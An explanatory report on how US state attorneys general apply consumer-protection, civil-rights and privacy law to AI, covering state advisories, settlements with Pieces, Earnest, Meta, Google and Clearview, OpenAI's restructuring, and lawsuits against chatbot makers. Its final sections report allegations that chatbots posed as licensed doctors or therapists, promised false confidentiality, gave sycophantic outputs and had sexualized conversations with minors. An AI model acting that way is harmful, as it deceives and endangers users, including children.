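# How US state attorneys general apply existing consumer-protection law to AI

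## The law and how attorneys general read it for AI

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and the governor appoints one in most of the others, including New Jersey. The office represents the state in court and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. Its main tool for that work is the state's UDAP statute, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. Every state has a version. Most legislatures passed theirs in the 1960s and 1970s, borrowing from the ban enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency.

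Legislators wrote these statutes without AI in mind, but attorneys general have begun to use them against AI products, together with civil-rights and privacy law. Lawyers who defend companies largely assume that attorneys general have the power to do so. In *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected attorneys general to fill the gap as the Trump administration rolled back federal AI policy. Another firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, told companies in *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026) that state regulators did not need to wait for AI legislation.

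### How a case runs

An investigation can start with consumer complaints, a news report, a former employee or a call from another state's office. Staff lawyers then usually send a civil investigative demand, which is an order to produce documents or give testimony before any lawsuit is filed. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand, but it cannot ignore it. This power matters a good deal for AI products because the company holds the test results, error logs and internal messages about known failures, and an outsider can seldom reconstruct them by using the product.

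Many inquiries stop there. If the lawyers find a problem, the company may sign a written settlement called an assurance. It accepts duties under the assurance, usually without admitting wrongdoing. If talks fail, the attorney general sues, normally in state court.

A court can issue an injunction, which orders a company to do or stop doing something, either temporarily while the case is pending or after finding a violation. A court that finds a violation can also make the company repay customers and impose a civil penalty for each violation. The penalty is up to $5,000 in Massachusetts, if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law, and up to $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law. If a Massachusetts court counted each of 10,000 sales of a falsely advertised product as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million.

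### Deception, unfairness and discrimination

A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to the consumer's decision. The attorney general generally does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer was misled.

A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. Under a common test, which Congress wrote into the FTC's statute in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Florida has invoked unfairness in a contested AI case. State laws differ, so the same conduct can be illegal in one state but not another. Massachusetts courts apply an older, looser test and consider, among other things, whether conduct is unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. Oregon's statute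 relies largely on a list of named practices.

Civil-rights statutes also distinguish intentional discrimination, called disparate treatment, from disparate impact, which is shown by a rule's unequal effect on a protected group and requires no proof of intent. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, part of the attorney general's department, gives an example of each in its *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025). For disparate treatment, it cites the federal employment commission's allegation that the tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. For disparate impact, it cites a 2019 study of software that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software had no data on race. Its designers used predicted medical spending as a stand-in for medical need,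 and the software underrated the risk of Black patients with serious needs because they had historically spent less.

A disparate-impact case often begins with a comparison of selection rates. If a hiring program passes 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can then defend the program as necessary to its business, and the next question is whether a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need.

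### The Massachusetts advisory

In April 2024 Andrea Campbell of Massachusetts became the first attorney general to publish guidance on how such laws apply to AI, according to the law firm Pierce Atwood's summary, *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence*. Her office addressed the document, *Attorney General Advisory*, to developers, suppliers and users of AI. The office starts from the premise that consumers cannot meaningfully opt out of most uses of AI and lack the skill to test them, while developers promise accuracy yet call their systems black boxes. It concludes that the state's UDAP law, chapter 93A, applies to AI as it does to any other product. The attorney general's existing regulations already define "product" to include services and intangible goods, so they cover software without a special category.

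Most of the document lists practices that the office considers unfair or deceptive and ties each to one of those regulations. Advertising a function that an AI system does not have is false advertising. Supplying a system that is defective, or impractical for the purpose advertised, is also a violation. For this the office relies on a 1999 decision about handguns by the state's highest court, which reasoned that a product's failure to meet basic performance standards is especially unfair when the average user cannot detect the danger or a warning cannot cure it. The list also covers breach of warranty, such as when a system performs in testing but is not robust enough for real use.

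The entry on misrepresentation has the most detail on how companies sell AI. It covers calling a system fully automated when people do part of the work, and making "untested and unverified claims" that a system equals or beats human accuracy, outperforms products without AI, is free from bias, resists malicious use or complies with the law. On this reading, a company breaks the law by making such a claim without checking it. The office applies the same regulation to deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots that trick people into a transaction or into giving up personal information.

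The advisory also applies chapter 93A to violations of other statutes. The state's data-security law, chapter 93H, requires companies to safeguard personal information and give notice of breaches, and the legislature expressly made it enforceable through chapter 93A. An AI company that leaves its users' data exposed can therefore face a UDAP case. The legal basis for discrimination cases is less direct. Chapter 151B forbids practices that are neutral in form but discriminatory in operation, and a regulation under chapter 93A makes it a violation to break state laws meant to protect public health, safety or welfare. Campbell's office writes that a breach of chapter 151B "may" create liability this way. The qualification is needed because in *Klairmont v. Gainsboro Restaurant* (2013), a case about building-code violations, the state's highest court held that breaking another law violates chapter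 93A only if the conduct is itself unfair or deceptive and takes place in trade or commerce.

In the advisory, the office states without qualification that the listed practices are unfair and deceptive. Campbell's press release of April 16, 2024, introduces the same list as practices that "may be considered" unfair and deceptive. The National Consumer Law Center republished the release (NCLC (2024)).

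### One claim, taken apart

If a company sold tenant-screening software to landlords and advertised it as more accurate than a leasing agent and free from bias, an investigator in Campbell's office would begin with what a reasonable landlord would take those words to mean. Both claims are factual and testable, so the company would struggle to defend them as mere sales talk.

The attorney general's office then sends a civil investigative demand for the tests, to find out whether the company had leasing agents and the software judge the same applicants and then checked both against who paid the rent. The advisory cites an FTC blog post that tells advertisers to ask themselves whether they can support their claims and whether they are promising better results than a product without AI. Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check* summarizes the post. If the company never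 made the comparison, the state has much of its case under the office's reading of the law, even if the software turns out to be good. The state can easily show that the claim mattered to landlords, since they are paying for accuracy.

Suppose instead that the company did test the software, but on a clean set of past tenancies, and that it does worse on live applications. The company's performance claim may then accurately describe the test but not the product, which is close to the advisory's warranty example. A claim that the software is "free from bias" is harder to defend under any test. The company would need error rates for every protected group, and an absolute claim fails if one group's rate differs markedly from the others.

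If the software rejects qualified Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, chapter 151B's ban on discrimination applies whatever the company advertised, and withdrawing the advertisement does not help. An unfairness claim may also fit these applicants' situation better than a deception claim, because they never saw the advertisement, did not choose the software, and had no practical way to avoid it.

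### What Oregon, New Jersey and California added

Oregon Attorney General Ellen Rosenblum issued AI guidance for businesses on December 24, 2024, as one of her last acts in office (Regulatory Oversight, *Oregon AG Rosenblum Issues AI Guidance for Businesses*, 2025). Its most demanding passage applies an Oregon law that requires sellers to disclose known material defects on delivery (Oregon Department of Justice, *Guidance from Attorney General Ellen Rosenblum*). The department reads this to mean that a developer that knows, or has reason to know, that its product regularly generates false information may break the law by not telling buyers and users. It adds that a developer may also be liable to consumers further down the chain with whom it had no contact. The guidance's other examples of possible violations include AI-written product reviews, invented "flash sales", chatbots that pose as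 human, and pricing software that raises the cost of lodging during a declared emergency.

Oregon also has a general consumer privacy statute, so its guidance covers privacy, which the Massachusetts guidance barely addresses. Developers who train on personal data must disclose it, and they need explicit consent for sensitive categories. They cannot rewrite an old privacy notice to cover data they have already collected. If a consumer withdraws consent, the company has 15 days to stop processing the data. Consumers can also opt out of profiling in decisions about matters such as housing, education or lending.

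New Jersey's guidance of January 2025 deals only with discrimination. Its main addition is that an employer, landlord or lender is liable for discrimination that results from its use of a tool, even if a vendor built the tool and the buyer does not understand how it works. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights also treats the use of a close proxy for a protected characteristic as disparate treatment. Its example is a landlord who wants only immigrant tenants, believing they will complain less, and uses software that selects applicants with taxpayer identification numbers instead of Social Security numbers. A typing test that cannot register an unconventional keyboard may also violate disability law by denying an applicant a reasonable accommodation.

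California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories on January 13, 2025, one for businesses generally and one for health care. The general advisory matters mainly because California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a breach of nearly any other law can become a UDAP claim without the extra step that Massachusetts requires. In the health advisory, Bonta's office reads state law as reserving the practice of medicine to licensed humans, and warns insurers against using AI to deny claims in ways that override a doctor's judgment about necessary care. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025), interpreted the advisories as showing a willingness to "push the limits" of existing law.

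### How the guidance has aged

Much of the federal material that Campbell's office cited to support its reading has since been revoked or withdrawn. The office took its definition of AI from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also cited a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) for the rule that a lender must give accurate and specific reasons for refusing credit even when an AI model made the decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular among the documents the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025. It also lists a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, which New Jersey had cited, and a 2022 interpretation of the states' power to enforce federal consumer-finance law. The bureau said the withdrawal of the 67 documents was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB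 Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The advisory also cites two FTC blog posts. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the commission deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025 and later deleted more about AI, but it does not name those two. The deletions matter in Massachusetts because chapter 93A directs courts to be guided by the FTC's interpretations of its own statute. But a staff blog post was never a strong interpretation, and the withdrawals did not change the underlying statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give reasons, and Congress's grant of enforcement power to the states is still in the US Code. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explained to lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn CFPB documents in litigation, including state UDAP cases.

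Oregon and New Jersey have since changed attorneys general, and neither successor appears to have dropped the guidance. Oregon's Department of Justice still had Rosenblum's document on its website in November 2025, nearly a year after she left, but this is weak evidence because a page can stay up without anyone deciding to keep it. The evidence is stronger in New Jersey. In March 2026, after a new governor had taken office, the state's Division on Civil Rights published an FAQ that keeps employers responsible for vendors' tools, as Boudjalis (2026) reports in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*.

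By then New Jersey had gone beyond guidance and adopted binding regulations. The Division's *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025. Under the rules, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group is unlawful unless it is necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. Both sides must bring empirical evidence, such as selection rates. In employment cases the complainant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, while in housing cases the landlord must prove that none does. The landlord can do so by showing which options it considered. A landlord who bought screening software without comparing it with other options will have little evidence of this kind.

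The rules specifically include automated hiring tools. One example is software that learns from a mostly male workforce and marks a woman down because her résumé lists "women's field hockey" where the men's list football. Another is facial analysis that developers tested mainly on white people without disabilities. A company that relies on a vendor's system must take reasonable steps to ensure that the system complies, but the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor points out that the company may still be liable if those steps are ineffective.

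The draft rules required an alternative to be "equally effective," but the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights removed that phrase after the state's ACLU affiliate and bar association objected. The Division explained that an alternative can count even if it is somewhat costlier or less efficient. This change is particularly important for AI because an employer cannot win simply by showing that its software is the fastest way to sort résumés. In a press release quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), New Jersey's attorney general presented the rules as securing state protections while the Trump administration reversed federal ones.

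### Does guidance settle anything?

None of the guidance documents binds a court. New Jersey's states in its first footnote that it adds no requirements and does not prejudge any particular use of a tool. A judge can read the statute differently from the attorney general, but until one does, a company has only the attorney general's opinion of what the law means. Companies may still feel they have to follow that opinion. When the CFPB withdrew its guidance documents, Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) described a worry that businesses had treated such documents as mandatory, despite their disclaimers, to avoid enforcement or damage to their reputation. An attorney general's advisory could likewise change how companies behave without a legislature's vote or a judge's review.

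The documents can also be vague about what they cover. Oregon's says it does not define AI precisely, then describes it as products that pass the Turing test, meaning their behavior is indistinguishable from a human's. Taken literally, this description excludes most of the lending and tenant-screening software the document later discusses.

Attorneys general reply that legislatures chose broad words so that the law would cover products nobody had yet invented. Campbell's office quotes a 1983 decision of the state's highest court, which described chapter 93A as a flexible set of guidelines meant "to grow and change with the times." On this view, the standard always applied to companies selling new products, and the advisory gives them early warning. Jim Rooney, head of the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the document in Campbell's press release because companies need to be able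 to use AI lawfully "in a predictable fashion". Massachusetts can add that its list rests on regulations that are already binding. When bankers complained that New Jersey's rules brought new standards and legal exposure, the Division similarly answered that the rules codify existing law. The dispute over "equally effective" suggests that some details were not settled beforehand, although the Division could point to state case law that had never used the phrase.

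The reply is convincing for claims about a product. A company knows whether it tested its software before calling it unbiased, and it doesn't need a new statute to know that the claim requires support. The reply is much less convincing for a product's performance. Campbell's office holds that a defective AI system violates chapter 93A, but every chatbot makes errors, and the advisory doesn't specify how frequent they must be to count as a defect. Oregon's duty to disclose depends on whether a product "regularly" generates false information, also with no rate specified. Settlements such as Massachusetts's with the student lender Earnest and Texas's with the health-software company Pieces give companies more concrete guidance, though only a court can decide whether the enforcers have read the statutes correctly.

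## What companies have agreed to in settlements

A settlement shows what an attorney general alleged and what the company agreed to in order to end the matter. No judge rules on the allegations, and the terms bind only the parties, so another company can still argue in court that the same conduct is legal.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that uses generative AI to draft summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the claim under the state's UDAP law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and announced a settlement in 2024 (Texas Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General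 Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). His office had concluded that the company's accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals (The HIPAA Journal, *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*).

Pieces paid no fine. In a five-year assurance, it agreed to define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers what types of data and models it used to train its products, what the products are for, and which risks to patients it knows of or reasonably could know of. It must also warn them about misuses that make errors more likely.

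Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it described as covering only how it reported that rate, not the safety of its products. This complaint has some merit, because Pieces agreed to disclose risks to patients, which is different from conceding that a product is unsafe. Pieces added that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations by severity. The lack of a common system is a fair defense against a charge of lying, but it also supports the state's remedy, because a hospital cannot interpret a "severe" error rate without knowing what the seller counts as severe.

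A hypothetical example, which does not use Pieces's own test data, shows how much evidence such a claim needs. Suppose clinicians compare *n* randomly chosen summaries with the patients' records and find no severe errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for small rates. If clinicians find no severe errors in 10,000 summaries, the upper bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000, or 30 times the advertised figure. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

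Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 12 people. If the sample contains one severe error, the clinicians need to check about 474,000 summaries to support the claim. If they overlook half of the severe errors they read, they need to check twice as many. Pieces had enough summaries to check, since it had generated more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But the claim depends on how many of those somebody checked, and how carefully.

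The meaning of an error rate also depends on the unit counted. If a company counts errors per statement and a typical summary contains 20 statements, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means that about 1 summary in 5,000 has a severe error. The duty to define each metric is meant to prevent this kind of ambiguity, but Pieces could comply fully without making its software any more accurate.

The assurance has legal force even though it includes no fine. Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a later breach of an assurance is prima facie evidence of a violation, so the state would win on that point unless the company produced evidence to rebut it. Pieces said that the attorney general could rescind the assurance on request after a year. About a year after the settlement, Smarter Technologies bought Pieces and announced a product that combines its clinical notes with hospital billing.

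### Earnest Operations

Massachusetts addressed the workings of a model in much more detail in its settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies. Most are based on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, which the office enforced through the state's UDAP law.

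Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a score, and applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. Until September 2017, part of the score came from the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's school, a US Department of Education figure for how often a school's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history could therefore get different scores because they had attended different schools. The attorney general's office alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points this way.

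If, for example, 40 of every 100 Black applicants and 20 of every 100 white applicants attended schools with high default rates, a penalty for those schools would affect Black applicants twice as often, including those who had always paid their bills. This is called disparate impact. Earnest might have defended the penalty by arguing that school default rates help predict whether a borrower will repay. Because the case settled, no judge weighed that argument or considered whether an applicant's own finances would have predicted repayment equally well.

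The office treated the lack of testing as a violation in its own right. It alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, never tested the effect of individual inputs, and never checked its human underwriters' decisions for bias. Company policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was lawful, but the officer never received a certificate. This allegation matters more to other AI companies than the one about school default rates, because it implies that deploying a lending model without testing it can be unfair or deceptive, whichever inputs the model uses.

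Human underwriters also contributed to the problem. Until 2018 they could override the model, using a five-page list of factors with no policy on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a better rate than their score justified. The office alleged that Earnest then designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce decisions made under the refinancing system, carrying over its arbitrary choices.

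Two more allegations involved simpler software. The first was that, until June 2023, an automatic rule rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card before anyone considered whether they could repay. The second was that Earnest sent some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times lacked the educational factors the models used, so they picked other reasons. When Earnest introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically, it sometimes failed to produce one, and an employee had to explain the rejection without being able to see why the lending model had rejected the applicant.

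Earnest agreed to stop using school default rates and school rankings, to drop the immigration rule, and to use lending models that people can interpret. It must test its models for discrimination every year and after certain events, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. An internal team must oversee this work and keep an inventory of each model's algorithms, training data, parameters and test results. For each application, the company must keep records of the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and, if it made the loan, whether the borrower later fell behind. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct a disputed decision, which is often impossible when a company has replaced its model and kept no records.

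A lender can carry out these duties with ordinary statistical methods, but they are less exact than they look. The assurance sets no limit on how large a difference between groups may be, and it prescribes no method for estimating race, which lenders generally may not ask student-loan applicants about. As a result, two companies could both test every year and draw opposite conclusions from the same gap.

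It is also hard to tell what changed for borrowers. Earnest had dropped the school default rate eight years before the settlement and the immigration rule two years before. The office published no approval rates by race and no count of the people affected. The attorney general may spend the $2.5 million on consumers but does not have to. Earnest's first compliance report could come as late as 330 days after the settlement took effect, followed by annual reports for three years. The reports go to the attorney general, and the assurance does not require either side to publish them. The office also promised to protect the confidentiality of the company's confidential information.

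### Texas against Meta and Google

The largest payments have come from a narrower law. Texas's 2009 Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act forbids companies from capturing a person's fingerprints, voiceprint or face geometry for commercial purposes without telling the person and getting consent. In February 2022, Paxton sued Meta under this act and the UDAP law over Tag Suggestions, a Facebook feature from 2011 that used facial recognition to suggest who was in a photo. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, Meta had turned the feature on automatically, and the software analyzed virtually every face in the photos people uploaded. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years.

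The size of the penalties explains much of Texas's bargaining power. Paxton sought up to $25,000 for each violation of the biometric law and up to $10,000 for each violation of the UDAP law, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*. Meta's $1.4 billion settlement equals the maximum biometric penalty for 56,000 violations, and Texas alleged that Meta had captured the data of millions of people. A court that counted one violation per person could in theory have ordered Meta to pay tens of billions. Texas had less bargaining power over Pieces, which had only a handful of hospital customers in the state and made a claim that would have taken a large study to disprove.

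Meta admitted nothing. It maintained that it had complied with the biometric law and had been clear with users, as reported in Biometric Update's *Meta's $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved*. The judgment that ended the case forbids Meta to violate either law with biometric data and requires it to notify Texas of relevant activities, planned or current. If Texas objects, the two sides have 60 days to resolve the matter, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Meta had announced the end of the feature in 2021, so the settlement matters mostly for whatever the company builds next. The court approved the agreement on the day the parties filed it, which suggests that the judge did not examine Texas's reading of the law in any depth. (Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay Texas more than $1 billion over social media and children, reported by The Texas Tribune (2026),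 is a separate matter.)

Texas's $1.375 billion settlement with Google is limited evidence about AI. The total covers claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data, and the Texas Attorney General's Office does not divide it among them in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Finalizes Historic Settlement with Google* (2025). In the biometric claims, Texas alleged that Google collected face geometry and voiceprints through products such as Google Photos and Google Assistant. In Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025), a Google spokesman called the matter "a raft of old claims" about policies the company had long since changed. Google told Michigan Public (2025) that the settlement required no new changes to its products.

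Google also settled after winning an important ruling. A trial judge had refused to dismiss the state's location suit for lack of personal jurisdiction, meaning power over an out-of-state defendant. Google appealed, and in *Google LLC v. The State of Texas*, with an opinion by Chief Justice Tijerina (2025), the appeals court reversed and dismissed the state's claims, as 660 AM The Answer's *Google, Texas settle data privacy case; Court dismisses suit* reports. Paxton asked the Texas Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling would let a company deceive millions of people it knew to be in Texas and escape Texas law because part of the deception took place in California. The parties settled before the court responded. Google evidently preferred paying to continuing to fight both the petition and a second suit over biometric data.

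### Clearview AI

Vermont's case against Clearview AI has so far failed on jurisdictional grounds. Clearview copies photos of people from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements, so a customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find others of the same person. Vermont first sued in 2020. In December 2023 Judge Helen Toor refused to rule for the state without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vermont Loses Summary Judgment Bid in Clearview Privacy Case* (2023). She reasoned that social norms were changing along with the technology, and that she could not decide what was "unfair" in this area from filings alone.

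Vermont Attorney General Charity Clark filed a new suit against Clearview AI in April 2025, which her office announced in *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (2025). The suit alleged that Clearview violated the state's UDAP law by collecting Vermonters' face data without their knowledge or consent. Biometric Update reported that Clark asked the court to order Clearview to delete the data, repay consumers and pay civil penalties.

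In December 2025, Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court dismissed *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* without deciding whether Clearview's conduct was unfair. He accepted that the company's database probably included Vermonters but found that Clearview had no customers in the state and had not aimed its collection at Vermont. The state pointed to a free trial Clearview had offered a Vermont bank, a federal customer with an office in Vermont, and the company's entry in the state's register of data brokers. Richardson found these links too slight, even taken together. He contrasted Clearview with Meta, which has contracts with Vermont users and had studied the state's teenagers to increase their use of Instagram.

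This distinction affects AI companies that build products from scraped data. Like Meta, a company that sells a chatbot to people in Vermont has customers there, which gives the state's courts a basis for jurisdiction. A company that only collects Vermonters' data and sells the results elsewhere may be outside their jurisdiction, even if its conduct is unfair. Richardson thought the state's concerns called for a legislative or administrative response. Clark's office said it was weighing its options and called on the legislature to act, according to VTDigger.

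State attorneys general also tried to block a private settlement with Clearview that they considered too weak. Private plaintiffs had brought a nationwide class action, and Clearview could not afford a large payment. Under the settlement, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was sold or went public, with a share of its revenue as a possible alternative. The stake was worth an estimated $51.75 million in January 2024. A federal judge allowed 22 states and the District of Columbia to oppose the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024). The judge approved the deal in March 2025.

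On appeal, a coalition of states objected that the deal did nothing to stop Clearview from using class members' faces. They argued that everyone in the class should at least be able to opt out of the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Two class members called it fundamentally unfair that the plaintiffs would recover more as the business they were suing over grew.

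The federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the approval on July 13, 2026, but for a different reason. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, wrote that the deal gave Illinois residents ten shares each and most other Americans one, and that nobody in the negotiations represented only the people with one share. The court saw no inherent problem with the equity stake or the absence of an injunction. The case went back to the trial court, where the parties may negotiate again.

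Hamilton's opinion suggests that general statutes may not be an adequate substitute for specific ones. Illinois has a biometric privacy law with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and the court considered claims under it the strongest in the case. It agreed with the trial judge that the claims under California, New York and Virginia law, including a claim under California's broad Unfair Competition Law, were "novel and untested" because none of those laws specifically targeted biometric data. The court was assessing the fairness of a settlement, so its remarks do not decide what the Unfair Competition Law means. Still, they help explain why Texas, which has a biometric statute, could get $1.4 billion from Meta.

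The main existing limit on Clearview also comes from the Illinois law. Under a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company may give private parties access to its database only in compliance with that law, and its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. Clearview has also extended its opt-out program or stopped doing business in some states that passed new biometric privacy laws.

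### OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI without accusing it of deceiving anyone. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. The law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose, which in OpenAI's case is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. A charity has no shareholders to enforce that duty, so the attorney general enforces it for the public. When OpenAI wanted to restructure the subsidiary to attract more investment, both attorneys general could have sued to block the plan.

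The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage over OpenAI that consumer-protection law seldom provides, because the company needed their cooperation before it could restructure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two offices. On October 28, 2025, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection to the revised plan, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a memorandum of understanding with the company.

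Under these terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. A safety committee of the foundation can order the company to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance. The company's chair, Bret Taylor, presented the outcome as a simpler structure with the nonprofit still in control.

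No UDAP settlement described above constrains a company's decisions this much. Pieces has to explain its error rate and Earnest has to test its models, but neither agreed to let a separate body halt a product. The restructuring commitments still depend heavily on the people who carry them out. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves. The committee's reviews and the notices to the attorneys general are largely not public, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether the commitments have delayed or changed a model.

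Few other states could do the same. Most AI developers are ordinary businesses with no charitable assets to protect, and an attorney general who objects to their products has to show that the company broke the law. Nine states have since sued OpenAI, and in those cases a judge can reject the state's reading of the statute.

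## Contested cases and what courts have decided

When a company refuses to settle, a judge can test the attorney general's reading of the law. By late November 2026, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI, and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, had filed for bankruptcy while facing state cases. But no court is known to have decided whether a chatbot's maker broke a state's UDAP law. The main rulings so far concern which court should hear a case and whether a private plaintiff's claims could go forward.

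### Early warnings

Character.AI lets people talk with AI "characters", which include celebrities, cartoon figures and supposed therapists. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an inquiry into it and 14 other services in December 2024, under two state laws on children's safety and data. In August 2025 he began investigating possible deception by Character.AI and Meta, whose AI Studio lets users build their own chatbots. He sent both companies civil investigative demands, which request evidence and are not findings of wrongdoing. His office said chatbots had posed as licensed mental-health professionals and promised confidentiality, although the terms of service let the companies record conversations and use them for advertising. Meta answered that it labels its chatbots as AI and tells users that they are not licensed professionals.

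The Texas theory raises a question that recurs in the later lawsuits. In an ordinary deception case, someone at the company wrote or approved the false claim, but here a model generated it in a private conversation, perhaps while playing a character another user had invented. An attorney general has to persuade a judge either that the output counts as the company's own statement or that selling a product that produces such statements is itself deceptive or unfair.

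A week after the Texas demands, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies about sexualized conversations between chatbots and children. Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. The letter can help a state prove that a later violation was willful, though it created no new duty. In Florida, for example, a company pays a civil penalty only if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that received the letter would struggle to claim that nobody had warned it.

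A warning letter about sexual conversations does little to show that a company knew its chatbot gave bad medical advice. Later in 2025 a coalition also warned the industry about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, became a main allegation against OpenAI.

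### Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company exposed minors to harm in violation of the state's consumer-protection law. In May, Pennsylvania sued on a different theory, asking a court to immediately stop the company from letting a chatbot present itself as a licensed doctor (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026). The governor's administration, rather than the attorney general, brought the Pennsylvania case through the Department of State and the State Board of Medicine (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor*, 2026).

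Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids any person or entity to hold itself out as a licensed medical professional without a license. To enforce this rule, the state doesn't have to show that a patient followed bad advice, or weigh the service's harms against its benefits, as it might under an unfairness test. The company's best defense is probably that it never claimed to be a doctor. Users had created more than 18 million characters on the service, and the state needs to attribute what one of them said to the company.

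Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with an offer from Disney to buy its assets for $20 million, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Families had also sued the company over the deaths and injuries of their children, so the state cases were at most one cause among several.

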